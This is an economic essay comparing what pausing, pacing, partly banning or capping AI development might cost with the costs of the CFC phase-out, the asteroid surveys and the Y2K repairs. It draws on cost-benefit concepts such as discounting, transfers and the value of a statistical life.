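# What restraining AI would cost, compared with past remedies for catastrophic risks

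## What does it mean to say that restraining AI costs more than past remedies?

Restraining artificial intelligence means slowing, capping or stopping its development or use through rules or agreements. Proposals range from a temporary halt on training stronger models to a lasting limit on models' capabilities. Most supporters of these proposals fear a catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping human control, and they often point to earlier dangers that people dealt with in time. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Astronomers have found most of the very large asteroids that come near the Earth. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits, a fault known as Y2K that threatened to crash computers on 1 January 2000.

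A common reply is that these successes were cheap, and that holding back AI would not be.

### The argument at full strength

CFC replacement, asteroid surveys and Y2K repairs were all remedies that removed a danger, or gave warning of it, while people kept the service they wanted. Du Pont, a large CFC producer, had argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that the company announced workable ones shortly after countries signed the treaty limiting CFCs. People could keep their refrigerators, although the new chemicals later proved to be strong greenhouse gases.

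More capable AI has no such substitute, because the capability that people fear is also the product they want. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, takes this argument furthest. Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth in general and make a single exception for AI. The essay argues in reply that AI able to replace human labour could raise growth rates tenfold or more, and would then drive nearly all innovation. Pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which was nominally a single technology but which most others turned out to need.

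The argument is that restraint differs in kind from a remedy, because it gives up the service that a remedy would keep, and that giving up this service would cost far more than any past remedy did. It's possible to accept the first claim and reject the second, since people sometimes give up a product that was never worth much.

### Costs, forgone benefits and transfers

"Cost" can mean several things, and a made-up example helps to separate them. A firm sells 1,000 refrigerators a year at $500 each. Labour and materials cost $400 per refrigerator, and the average buyer would have paid up to $700. The average sale therefore creates $300 of value, $100 as profit for the firm and $200 for the buyer. The total is $300,000 a year.

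Suppose the government bans the coolant, and a safe replacement adds $10 to the cost of making each refrigerator. The firm still sells 1,000 a year, so society is poorer by $10,000 a year. This is a resource cost, because the extra labour and materials that go into the new coolant can't be used for anything else. Whether the firm raises its price or accepts a smaller profit affects who pays, but not the total.

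Now suppose that the government allows the old coolant but taxes each refrigerator $10. The firm is again $10,000 worse off, but the treasury is $10,000 better off, so the tax is a transfer. *The Green Book* (2026), the manual that UK officials must follow when they assess spending proposals, treats transfers as making society neither richer nor poorer in themselves, but warns that they usually have side effects that do.

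If the government bans refrigerators and nothing can replace them, society loses $300,000 a year. This forgone benefit is thirty times the cost of the new coolant. The firm's lost revenue of $500,000 overstates the loss, because $400,000 worth of labour and materials can now make other things, while its lost profit of $100,000 understates it, because it excludes what buyers lose. The loss also depends on what people do next. It falls by half if buyers turn to ice boxes and each gets $150 of value from one beyond its price, and it rises if the firm's workers spend a year unemployed.

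Share prices measure the loss to society even less accurately. A share is a claim on one company's future profits, so its price reflects the firm's $100 but not the buyer's $200. It also changes with interest rates and investors' fear. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, which an investor published in May 2026 out of concern for their own holdings, models a two-year international halt from the start of 2028. In the model, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls 27.8 percent, or $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6 percent, or $12.7 trillion, a year later. The recovery of over $7 trillion is largely due to the investor's assumption that panic and forced selling would initially push prices too low.

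The length of the pause barely affects the result. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5 percent and a four-year pause lowers it by 29.6 percent, though four years without better AI would presumably cost society considerably more than one.

One commenter objected that the model seemed to equate the market with the economy, and another pointed out that money leaving AI shares goes into the next-best industry. Both are valid criticisms of using the index to measure the loss to society, but they don't show that the loss would be small. Share prices don't measure how much customers benefit from AI, and if AI is anywhere near as useful as electricity, customers could lose much more than shareholders.

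### Putting every figure on one scale

Costs that fall in different years have to be converted before anyone can add them up. Analysts usually convert them to present value, which expresses a stream of future sums as one sum today and counts later money for less. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $1,000 due in thirty years is worth $412 now. At 2 percent it is worth $552. Governments have not settled on a rate. The US guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, used 3 percent as its default estimate in 2003. A revision in November 2023 moved to 2 percent, but in February 2025 the government rescinded it and went back to the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, describes the 2023 revision section by section. The choice of rate hardly matters for a software repair due next year, but it matters a great deal for AI because much of the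 expected benefit is decades away.

The estimated cost also depends on how many years are counted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that spends a year on safety research alone and then resumes development, putting all its spare computing power into more safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose the full value of the services over two years, but only 13 percent of it over five. The British manual sets a standard horizon of ten years for regulations and sixty for infrastructure, and the estimated cost of restraining AI could be small on one and ruinous on the other.

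To compare cases of very different sizes, the simplest unit is a share of one year's gross domestic product (GDP), taken for the year and the place that paid. World GDP in 2025 was $111.3 trillion, according to World Bank figures in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), so 1 percent is about $1.1 trillion. It makes a large difference whether that 1 percent is:

- **A single payment.** The cost is 1 percent of one year's GDP.
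- **A payment every year for twenty years.** The present value at 3 percent is about 15 percent of one year's GDP, even if the economy doesn't grow.
- **A cut in the growth rate, from 3 percent to 2.** The loss is 1 percent of GDP in the first year and almost 18 percent by the twentieth.

Most remedies cost money once or for a limited number of years. The case against restraining AI is that it would slow growth, so comparing the two percentages without converting them would understate the cost of restraint. Under the British manual, officials are supposed to leave GDP out of their appraisals because most proposals are too small to affect it. Restraining AI is an exception if the electricity comparison is even partly right.

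Deaths also need a price to go on the same scale. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small cuts in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current figure, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The method is the same and only prices and incomes have changed, so studies from different years need adjusting before comparison.

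The measure works for small risks but not for enormous ones. Multiplying $14.2 million by eight billion people gives about a thousand years of world output, which nobody could pay. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites Posner's estimate of $600 trillion for human extinction, a little over five years of output. These two estimates for the same event differ by a factor of nearly 200, so neither is much use as a price.

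Each of these figures is also a difference between what happened under the restraint and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). The British manual calls the counterfactual "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it in the comparison as a benchmark. For AI, the counterfactual is very uncertain. Martens (2024) reports estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth that range from 0.5 to 10 percent a year. The counterfactual also includes any chance of the catastrophe itself, so counting all the expected growth as a loss assumes that unrestrained AI would have gone well.

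### Four kinds of restraint

How much of the benefit disappears for good depends on the restraint.

A **pause** is a period in which no one develops more capable models. It postpones the gains from those models, but people can keep using existing ones. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, says people could also still adjust models with small amounts of extra training, improve the software around them, reorganise companies to use them, and run data centres more efficiently. Guthmann had seen no great analysis of how much growth would remain during a pause. Supporters of a pause tend to expect plenty of growth after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose research group wants the United States and China to agree on a temporary pause, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

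Postponement still costs something. If AI would have raised output by 10 percent a year, and a one-year pause stopped all of that growth, output in each later year would be about 9 percent lower than without the pause, for as long as such growth lasted. People would reach each level of income a year later. The lost income would never be recovered, and anyone who died during the delay would miss the later gains.

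The delay need not grow once the pause is over. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. This assumes that computing power keeps growing regardless of the rules. If a pause discouraged investment in chips and data centres, the delay would be longer than the pause. This is one way a fall in share prices could lead to a real loss.

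**Pacing** lets development continue, but more slowly or under set conditions, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research. The gap with unrestrained development can then keep widening. In the investor's share-price model, regulators let AI improve at only half its unrestrained rate after the two-year pause. AI revenue in 2040 is then $26 trillion, against $200.6 trillion with no restraint. A two-year delay alone would have left it at $100.9 trillion, the unrestrained figure for 2038. The slower pace after the pause accounts for the other $75 trillion of the gap. The sums themselves deserve little weight, since the unrestrained figure for 2040 is nearly twice today's world output. But even with different numbers, a mild, lasting rule can cost more than a strict, temporary one.

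A **ban on some uses**, such as AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor, gives up AI's advantage over the next-best way of doing the job for as long as the ban lasts, just as a ban on refrigerators would give up their advantage over ice boxes. Models keep improving for other purposes during the ban, so if it ends, the banned use can resume with the latest models, but patients don't recover the benefits they missed.

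A **permanent cap on capability** gives up everything that only models above the cap could have done. The electricity comparison fits this restraint best, but even here the size of the loss is disputed. A commenter on the essay argued that if basic AI intelligence stopped at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year, as people adapted existing models to robots and other work. The person who replied was sceptical and fairly pointed out that limits on chips would slow robotics too. The two also disagreed about whether robots could take over a tenth of manual labour by 2030 under a pause, so at least part of their dispute can be tested over time.

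This argument is therefore strongest against a cap and weaker against a short pause. Its defenders can answer that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent.

### Three tests

We can compare past cases with AI by asking how large the loss was, who bore it, and whether the technology would have been profitable without the restraint.

The size of the loss is the net loss to society as a share of GDP, excluding transfers and accounting for whatever people used instead.

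Who bears the cost matters because a small loss to a few companies can provoke more opposition than a large one spread over everybody. The owners of data centres know exactly what they stand to lose, but people who would have used an AI system that was never built won't lobby for it, because they don't know what they are missing. Much of what the owners have spent is a sunk cost, which they can't recover whatever happens next. The British manual excludes sunk costs from a decision and counts only what the buildings and chips could still do, but shareholders and lenders are unlikely to disregard the money already spent.

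The third question matters because an industry's hopes can overstate the loss. If a product would have failed anyway, forbidding it costs little, even if its makers had promised a lot. For AI, the answer is still unknown. Martens estimated in 2024 that productivity in advanced economies would have to grow by 3 percent a year to sustain the projected rise in the cost of AI models to 2030. But a technology can disappoint its investors and still be worth a great deal to everyone else. If competition had pushed the price of the invented firm's refrigerators down to $400, the firm would have made no profit, and each buyer would have been $300 better off.

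## What did replacing CFCs cost, and who bore it?

Researchers at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and for fifty years the chemicals seemed close to ideal because they were cheap and non-toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and cars, propel sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because it survives the reaction. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so people would get more skin cancer and cataracts if there were less ozone.

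The version of the Montreal Protocol that countries signed in 1987 froze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by 20 percent in 1993 and halved it in 1998. It also froze the use of halons, related chemicals in fire extinguishers, from about 1992. Later amendments required a complete phase-out of CFCs, which rich countries had to finish by the end of 1995. The most detailed official estimate of the cost dates from 1988 and covers only the halving.

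### The official estimate

US agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this before it applied the treaty at home. For the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), engineers listed ways to cut each use of CFCs, such as substitute chemicals, recycling or giving up the product. They priced the extra materials, labour, energy, equipment and research each would take. The EPA then used a computer model to find the cheapest combination that would meet the limits, and converted all costs up to 2075 to present value at 2 percent a year.

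In the case closest to the treaty, the cost to the United States would be $21 billion in 1985 dollars if industry adapted quickly and $40 billion if it adapted slowly. That is between 0.5 and 0.9 percent of US GDP in 1985, which was about $4.3 trillion, spread over almost ninety years. In equal annual payments, $21 billion comes to about $500 million a year, or roughly 0.01 percent of GDP.

The benefits were far larger than the costs. Without controls, the EPA expected CFC use to grow by about 4 percent a year until 2000, then 2.5 percent a year until 2050, and at least half of the ozone layer to disappear by the end of the 21st century. With the treaty, the loss by 2075 would be about 2 percent. The treaty would prevent about 3.65 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075. The EPA valued each death avoided at $3 million, raised that value over time in line with incomes,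 and discounted the result.

Avoided deaths account for $3,440 billion, or 96 percent, of the $3,575 billion total benefit. Of the rest, $74 billion comes from non-fatal skin cancers, $3 billion from cataracts, and $58 billion from crops, fish, plastics and ports. The total benefit is 170 times the lower cost estimate.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6 percent instead of 2, the value of the avoided deaths falls from $3,440 billion to $54 billion, and the cost falls to $5 billion. In the least favorable combination the EPA tried, a 6 percent rate and $2 million per life, the benefit is still seven times the cost. At 2 percent, the benefits other than avoided deaths come to $135 billion, more than three times the higher cost estimate.

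The ratio of 170 is also weak because the benefits depend on other countries cutting their CFCs, while the $21 billion covers only American spending. When the EPA modelled the United States acting alone, the cost was the same but the benefit fell to $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. The treaty would therefore have been worth the cost to Americans even if no other country had joined.

The estimate of deaths prevented has fallen by over a third since 1988. The EPA updated its model in 2020, and the *Montreal Protocol Fact Sheet* (2026), from the environmental institute IGSD, reports the new estimate that the treaty, now much stricter, will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The benefit was so far above the cost that this reduction doesn't change the conclusion.

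The EPA's cost estimate left out temporary layoffs, administration and any unknown hazards of the substitutes. Those hazards turned out to matter, because many new refrigerators and car air conditioners used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate. In 2016, countries agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs, so part of the world's cooling equipment is now being replaced a second time.

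### What a full phase-out cost

The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated that a complete end to CFCs would cost $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion a year worldwide, in 1990 dollars. Each figure was about 0.03 percent of annual output, as US GDP was then about $6.0 trillion and world GDP about $23 trillion. Twenty years of the US cost, discounted at 3 percent, would have a present value of about 0.5 percent of one year's GDP, close to the EPA's lower figure.

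Most of the Academies' estimate consists of small additions to the price of new equipment. They assumed an extra $60 for a refrigerator, $50 for a car air conditioner and $25,000 for each large office-building chiller. They also assumed that substitutes would cost two to three times as much as CFCs. They did not count taxes, halons or equipment that owners would have to scrap early.

The highest estimate came from an opponent of the phase-out. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman 1994), a study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated the cost for American cooling equipment alone at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over the ten years from 1994, or $445 to $994 per household. US GDP was about $7.3 trillion in 1994, so the total was between 0.6 and 1.4 percent of one year's output, or 0.06 to 0.14 percent a year for ten years. Lieberman thought the phase-out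 would probably become the most expensive environmental measure up to that time.

Lieberman and the Academies hardly differ on new refrigerators. The study adds $50 to $100 to the price of each. The largest item is old cars. Americans owned about 140 million vehicles with CFC air conditioners, and Lieberman assumed that each would need two more services, each costing $100 to $150 more than before, for a total of $28 billion to $42 billion.

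Part of this is a transfer. The wholesale price of the usual refrigerant had risen from less than $1 a pound to between $8 and $10. Federal tax made up $4.35 of the new price, and much of the rest was a mark-up due to scarcity, since the chemical was no harder to make than before. The extra labour and the equipment garages now had to use to capture old refrigerant were real resource costs.

The next largest item is electricity, at between zero and $32.1 billion. Studies by the EPA, the Department of Energy and industry had found that equipment without CFCs used little or no extra power. Lieberman fairly objected that these studies compared new CFC-free machines with old CFC machines, when people would have bought better machines anyway. But the $32.1 billion is a possible cost rather than a measured one, because it is the middle of a range that the study describes as hypothetical.

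The study also contains an arithmetic error. It counts 200,000 small businesses spending $250 to $500 each, which comes to $50 million to $100 million, but lists the sum as $0.5 billion to $1.0 billion. Correcting this lowers the study's total by only about 1 percent. Lieberman also left out foam, solvents and sprays, which together made up more than half of CFC use. That omission makes the total lower, although according to a note in the study, replacements for solvents and cleaning agents were effective and economical.

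| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | US, CFCs halved and halons frozen, to 2075 | $21–40 billion, present value | 0.5–0.9% in total |
| National Academies | US, full CFC phase-out | $2.0 billion a year | 0.03% each year |
| National Academies | World, full CFC phase-out | $6.3 billion a year | 0.03% each year |
| Lieberman | US cooling equipment, 1994–2003 | $44.5–99.4 billion over ten years | 0.6–1.4% in total |

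These figures use different years' dollars and cover different rules, so not all of the differences between them reflect disagreement. They are similar in scale, and even the highest is less than the United States would lose in two years if its growth fell from 3 percent to 2.

### Who paid

Consumers paid most of the cost of replacing CFCs, in amounts few would have noticed except when a car needed new refrigerant. Some businesses faced larger bills. Lieberman put the cost of converting a typical supermarket at $45,000, and a large chiller at $10,000 to well over $100,000.

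In the early years, much of the extra money buyers paid would go to CFC makers. Limiting supply while demand stayed strong would raise prices, so producers would earn more on each ton they were still allowed to sell. The EPA expected these transfers to reach between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion by 2000, compared with resource costs of $1.0 billion to $2.7 billion over the same period. It also warned that producers who profited from the shortage would have a reason to delay the substitutes that would end it. If other industries were slow to conserve CFCs, a two-year delay could add more than $10 billion to the transfers.

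In August 1988, the agency proposed fees or other rules to take these profits away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, officials feared a windfall of $7.2 billion. DuPont replied that it expected no windfall and that a fee would only slow the development of alternatives. Congress taxed CFCs anyway, and the tax made up almost half of the refrigerant price Lieberman found in 1994.

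Developing countries did not see why they should pay to repair the damage when industrialised countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs. In 1990, rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to help pay for new equipment and technology. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The grants are transfers between countries, but they buy machinery and training, which are resource costs. In total, the grants equal about 0.004 percent of world output in 2025.

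That total now covers much more than CFCs. The Multilateral Fund's *2025 milestone year Montreal Protocol implementation* reports that four-fifths of the $138 million it approved in 2025 went to projects on HFCs and on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), earlier substitutes that do some damage to ozone. Donors are also giving less. Their previous contribution was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. An expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but governments approved $695 million in November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

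### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont had over half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, and at first it fought hard against restrictions. In 1975 a spokesman warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. In 1986 the company came out in support of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests.

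The $8 billion a year was about 0.5 percent of US GDP at the time. This was the size of the industries that made or used CFCs, not what society would lose by giving CFCs up. The Academies' later estimate of the annual cost is roughly a fifteenth as large, relative to GDP.

Shoppers and companies that used CFCs acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other brands followed, and federal agencies then moved to ban most aerosol uses. American CFC makers were left with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. By the mid-1980s, DuPont was selling its main CFCs at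 thin margins and giving large customers heavy discounts.

DuPont had identified several replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all of them were too toxic or too expensive to sell. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Customers would keep buying CFCs as long as they stayed legal, so a limit on CFCs would create a market for substitutes. DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. They would also need factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could build.

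Customers had little reason to resist, because CFCs accounted for very little of the price of the products they bought. A domestic refrigerator contained about a kilogram of CFCs, worth $2.25 at the price the Academies used, and most refrigerators cost $500 or more. Even if CFCs became ten times as expensive, they would add only about $20 to the cost of a refrigerator. Manufacturers worried more about having to redesign products in a hurry or abandon equipment that still worked.

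DuPont also feared that the United States would impose a strict ban of its own, as it had with aerosols, and leave European rivals free to expand again, whereas a treaty would bind everyone. The company declared support for limits in September 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont said it had followed the science. One executive told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that by then DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years. Both accounts can be partly true, since the company's 1986 internal review found that rising CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario tested.

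The strategy only partly worked. Electronics firms had been buying CFC-113, a cleaning solvent that was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Instead of waiting for a new chemical, they switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Congress taxed CFCs and limited HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 percent of the old demand. The clearest losers were small CFC producers, especially in developing countries, that could not afford to make the substitutes. Still, a large producer with thin margins could expect to sell the same customers something more profitable, whereas an AI company that had to stop training stronger models might have nothing comparable to offer.

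### Were the forecasts too high?

By 1987, the CFC industry was giving modest estimates of what regulation would cost. CFCs are often used as an example of industry always exaggerating such costs, and DuPont's warning in 1975 fits that view, but these later estimates do not. In May 1987, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers summarised the estimates for officials preparing the American position on the treaty. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987) reported that industry put the cost of a freeze at about $1 billion up to 2000, while the EPA put the cost of a 30 percent cut at about $4 billion. The two rules differ, so the figures do not show that industry was more optimistic than the EPA. The Council estimated that the benefits of a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would be about 100 times the costs.

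Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared published forecasts of marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more kilogram of a chemical, with what happened in the market. Market prices help to show this cost. When a government caps supply, users who can switch for less than the price of CFCs do so, and the rest keep buying. The price therefore settles near what it costs the last user who switches.

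The forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main chemicals in foam and cooling, and slightly too low for CFC-113. Those from August 1988, after the treaty and in the same month as the EPA's analysis, appear to have been too low. Electronics firms gave up CFC-113 quickly, but the 1986 result suggests that doing so cost more than forecasters had expected.

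This makes the EPA's $21 billion look low rather than high, at least for the years Hammitt could check. The EPA itself thought its long-run estimates were probably too high, because engineers would find methods nobody had yet thought of. Prices in the 1990s can't show whether it was right about costs up to 2075, but they give some reason to distrust a rule of thumb that cuts every forecast of regulatory cost by half or more, including forecasts for AI.

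By 1994, HFC-134a, the most common replacement, cost at least $7 a pound, about seven times the old price of CFCs. DuPont had correctly predicted an increase to five to ten times the old price, while the Academies had assumed only two to three times. But some of the $7 was profit on patented chemicals, so the resource cost was lower.

### Would acting earlier have cost more?

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its limits on CFCs in sprays to other uses, and eventually banning CFCs, but nothing came of the proposal for years. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives in the early 1980s. When industry accepted in 1986 that limits were coming, it conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. If the research had continued, substitutes might have been ready before countries signed the treaty.

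Starting ten years earlier might have added roughly $4 billion to the $21 billion cost, or about 0.1 percent of GDP in 1985. At the EPA's discount rate of 2 percent, paying the same costs ten years sooner raises their present value by about a fifth. This estimate assumes that substitutes would have been as cheap in 1980 as in 1990, which is doubtful.

On the other hand, an earlier start could have allowed a slower transition. Much of Lieberman's total comes from cars and chillers that outlasted the supply of CFCs. Such equipment often lasts ten to twenty-five years, so fifteen years' notice would have let owners wear out much of it before they had to convert or replace it. Lieberman also objected to the speed of the phase-out, arguing that the 1995 deadline pushed at least ten new refrigerants onto the market at once, many of which would soon be obsolete. A slower schedule, Lieberman argued,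 would have let engineers settle on the best ones.

In 1982 and 1983, however, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent. A regulator who insisted on a phase-out then would have been asking people to pay more just as scientists were becoming less worried. British scientists did not discover the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985.

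## What did asteroid surveys and the Y2K repairs cost?

For more than a decade, the United States spent less than $6 million a year searching for dangerous asteroids. Unlike replacing CFCs, the search didn't require changing products that millions of people used.

### What the asteroid money bought

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within about 30 million miles of the Earth's orbit. One more than a kilometre wide could cause a global catastrophe. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of objects that size within ten years. *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of a congressional hearing held that May, records that NASA had just doubled its search budget to $3 million a year. A physicist from Los Alamos National Laboratory told the hearing that this was still a third to a half too low.

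In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Weiler (2002) told Congress that astronomers had found 619 of roughly 1,000 such objects. By 2014 they had found about 95 percent, according to *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014). The annual budgets from 1998 to 2014 totaled about $140 million, less than 0.001 percent of US GDP in 2014.

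That sum leaves out telescopes that other programmes had already paid for, as well as scientific missions to asteroids and comets. Weiler put NASA's past and planned spending on those missions at about $1.6 billion. NASA would have flown many of them for science anyway, so most of their cost shouldn't be counted as part of the search.

Smaller objects are harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An object of that size strikes about once every 5,000 years and could devastate a region. Congress provided no money for the task, and NASA went on spending less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). The budget began to grow only after 2010. Dreier attributes the early increases largely to NASA's plans to send astronauts to an asteroid, which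 required finding a suitable one.

Two spacecraft account for most of the later growth. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed the first, DART, into a small asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. DART cost $324.5 million including the launch, according to The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission*. The second, NEO Surveyor, is an infrared space telescope that will detect dark asteroids by their heat.

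Underfunding can make a cheap programme more expensive, as happened with NEO Surveyor, NASA's asteroid-hunting telescope. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, while the launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028. The project had expected to need $174.2 million in 2023 but received $90 million. Its managers put off work and renegotiated contracts, which alone added $136 million. The project has since made up some time, and the launch is on track for 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*.

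The table shows selected fiscal years, without adjusting for inflation. The latest figures come from the budget request that NASA (2025) sent to Congress.

| Fiscal year | Search and planetary defence budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $3 million | *Asteroids* |
| 2002–2009 | About $4 million a year | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2010 | $5.8 million | Dreier |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Dreier |
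| 2014 | $40.5 million | Dreier |
| 2018 | $76 million | Dreier |
| 2019 | $157 million | Dreier |
| 2023 | $135.5 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | NASA |
| 2026, requested | $304.2 million | NASA |
| 2028, projected | $81.0 million | NASA |

Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reports that a congressional committee's figure for 2027 is $283.7 million. Funding is projected to drop in 2028, mostly because construction ends.

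From 1998 to 2024, NASA spent about $1.4 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, if Dreier's projections for 2020 to 2022 were roughly right. That is about 0.005 percent of US GDP in 2024. For this money, astronomers found nearly all of the kilometre-sized objects and, by April 2025, about 45 percent of those at least 140 metres wide. NEO Surveyor is meant to raise that 45 percent to 90 percent within twelve years of operation.

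An asteroid survey gives people information about whether they need to act, early enough for them to do so. It doesn't move an asteroid or take any product off the market. In January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent, so NASA alerted other US agencies and the United Nations. Further observations in February cut the chance to almost nothing. If they had confirmed a collision course, governments would have had to pay for a deflection mission or an evacuation as well as the survey.

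The nearest equivalent to asteroid surveys for AI is testing models for dangerous abilities, which can also be cheap and doesn't stop companies from selling their models. The large costs would begin if the tests found a dangerous ability and a government then stopped a company from selling or improving its model. The cost of asteroid surveys is therefore little help in estimating the cost of restraining AI.

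### How programmers repaired the date fault

From the 1950s, programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. This worked as long as every date fell in the same century. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 99 to get 39. A year later, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Depending on the program, the error could cause a wrong bill, a rejected record or a crash.

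Many machines contained chips with the same fault. A chip that timed the flow through a pump, for example, might subtract a starting time in 1999 from a finishing time in 2000 and get a negative duration. If the pump was off at midnight, both times would fall in the new year and the chip might work normally. Engineers often couldn't tell which would happen without inspecting the equipment.

Programmers could rewrite years with four digits, or add a rule that, for example, read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and higher numbers as years in the 1900s. Making the change was usually cheap, but finding every place that needed it was expensive. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, gives the example of the railway company Union Pacific. It had 7,000 programs with 12 million lines of code and expected the conversion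 to take 200,000 hours of work, or a year for 100 people.

Some experts estimated that testing took up to half of the total cost of Y2K repairs, because a correction could introduce new errors. Some specialists found that 5 to 10 percent of programs still had defects after repair and extensive checks. Ford concluded that the chips in its cars had no hidden date problem, so the money it spent checking them paid for information, as money spent on an asteroid survey does.

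### What the repairs cost

Brown and Campbell estimated that American companies and governments would spend about $100 billion on Y2K repairs between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per resident. They based the total on several estimates that used cautious methods, but warned that it was hard to measure. The 500 largest companies accounted for more than $35 billion, and the federal government for more than $8 billion. Spending peaked at about $32 billion in 1998, according to Nextgov's *Biggest Y2K costs behind U.S* (1999).

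Total spending on Y2K repairs was about 1.1 percent of one year's US GDP, and spending in the peak year was about 0.35 percent. Since the American economy was close to full employment, the programmers who repaired dates would otherwise have done other useful work. Most of the spending was therefore a resource cost, although some went to new equipment that owners would have bought eventually.

Worldwide estimates vary more. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports that John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, put the total at $200 billion. He counted $100 billion for the United States and the same amount for the rest of the world, which looks like a round guess. Several years earlier, the consultancy Gartner had forecast $300 billion to $600 billion, based on the amount of code in use and a cost per line. Gartner sold advice about Y2K, so it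 had some commercial interest in the problem seeming large.

| Estimate | Period or type | Cost | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell, United States | 1995–2001 | About $100 billion | 1.1% |
| Koskinen, world | Spending up to the changeover | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| Gartner, world | Forecast from the mid-1990s | $300–600 billion | 0.9–1.8% |

### Was the money wasted?

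Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending on Y2K repairs had been unnecessary, because countries that spent little also had few failures.

Brown and Campbell's study makes this argument harder to dismiss because they identified the least prepared countries and sectors before anyone knew the outcome. They considered China less prepared than America's other big trading partners, and Russia and several eastern European countries probably even less prepared. Within the United States, they thought schools, health care and small businesses were furthest behind. None of these had a breakdown on the scale many people had feared.

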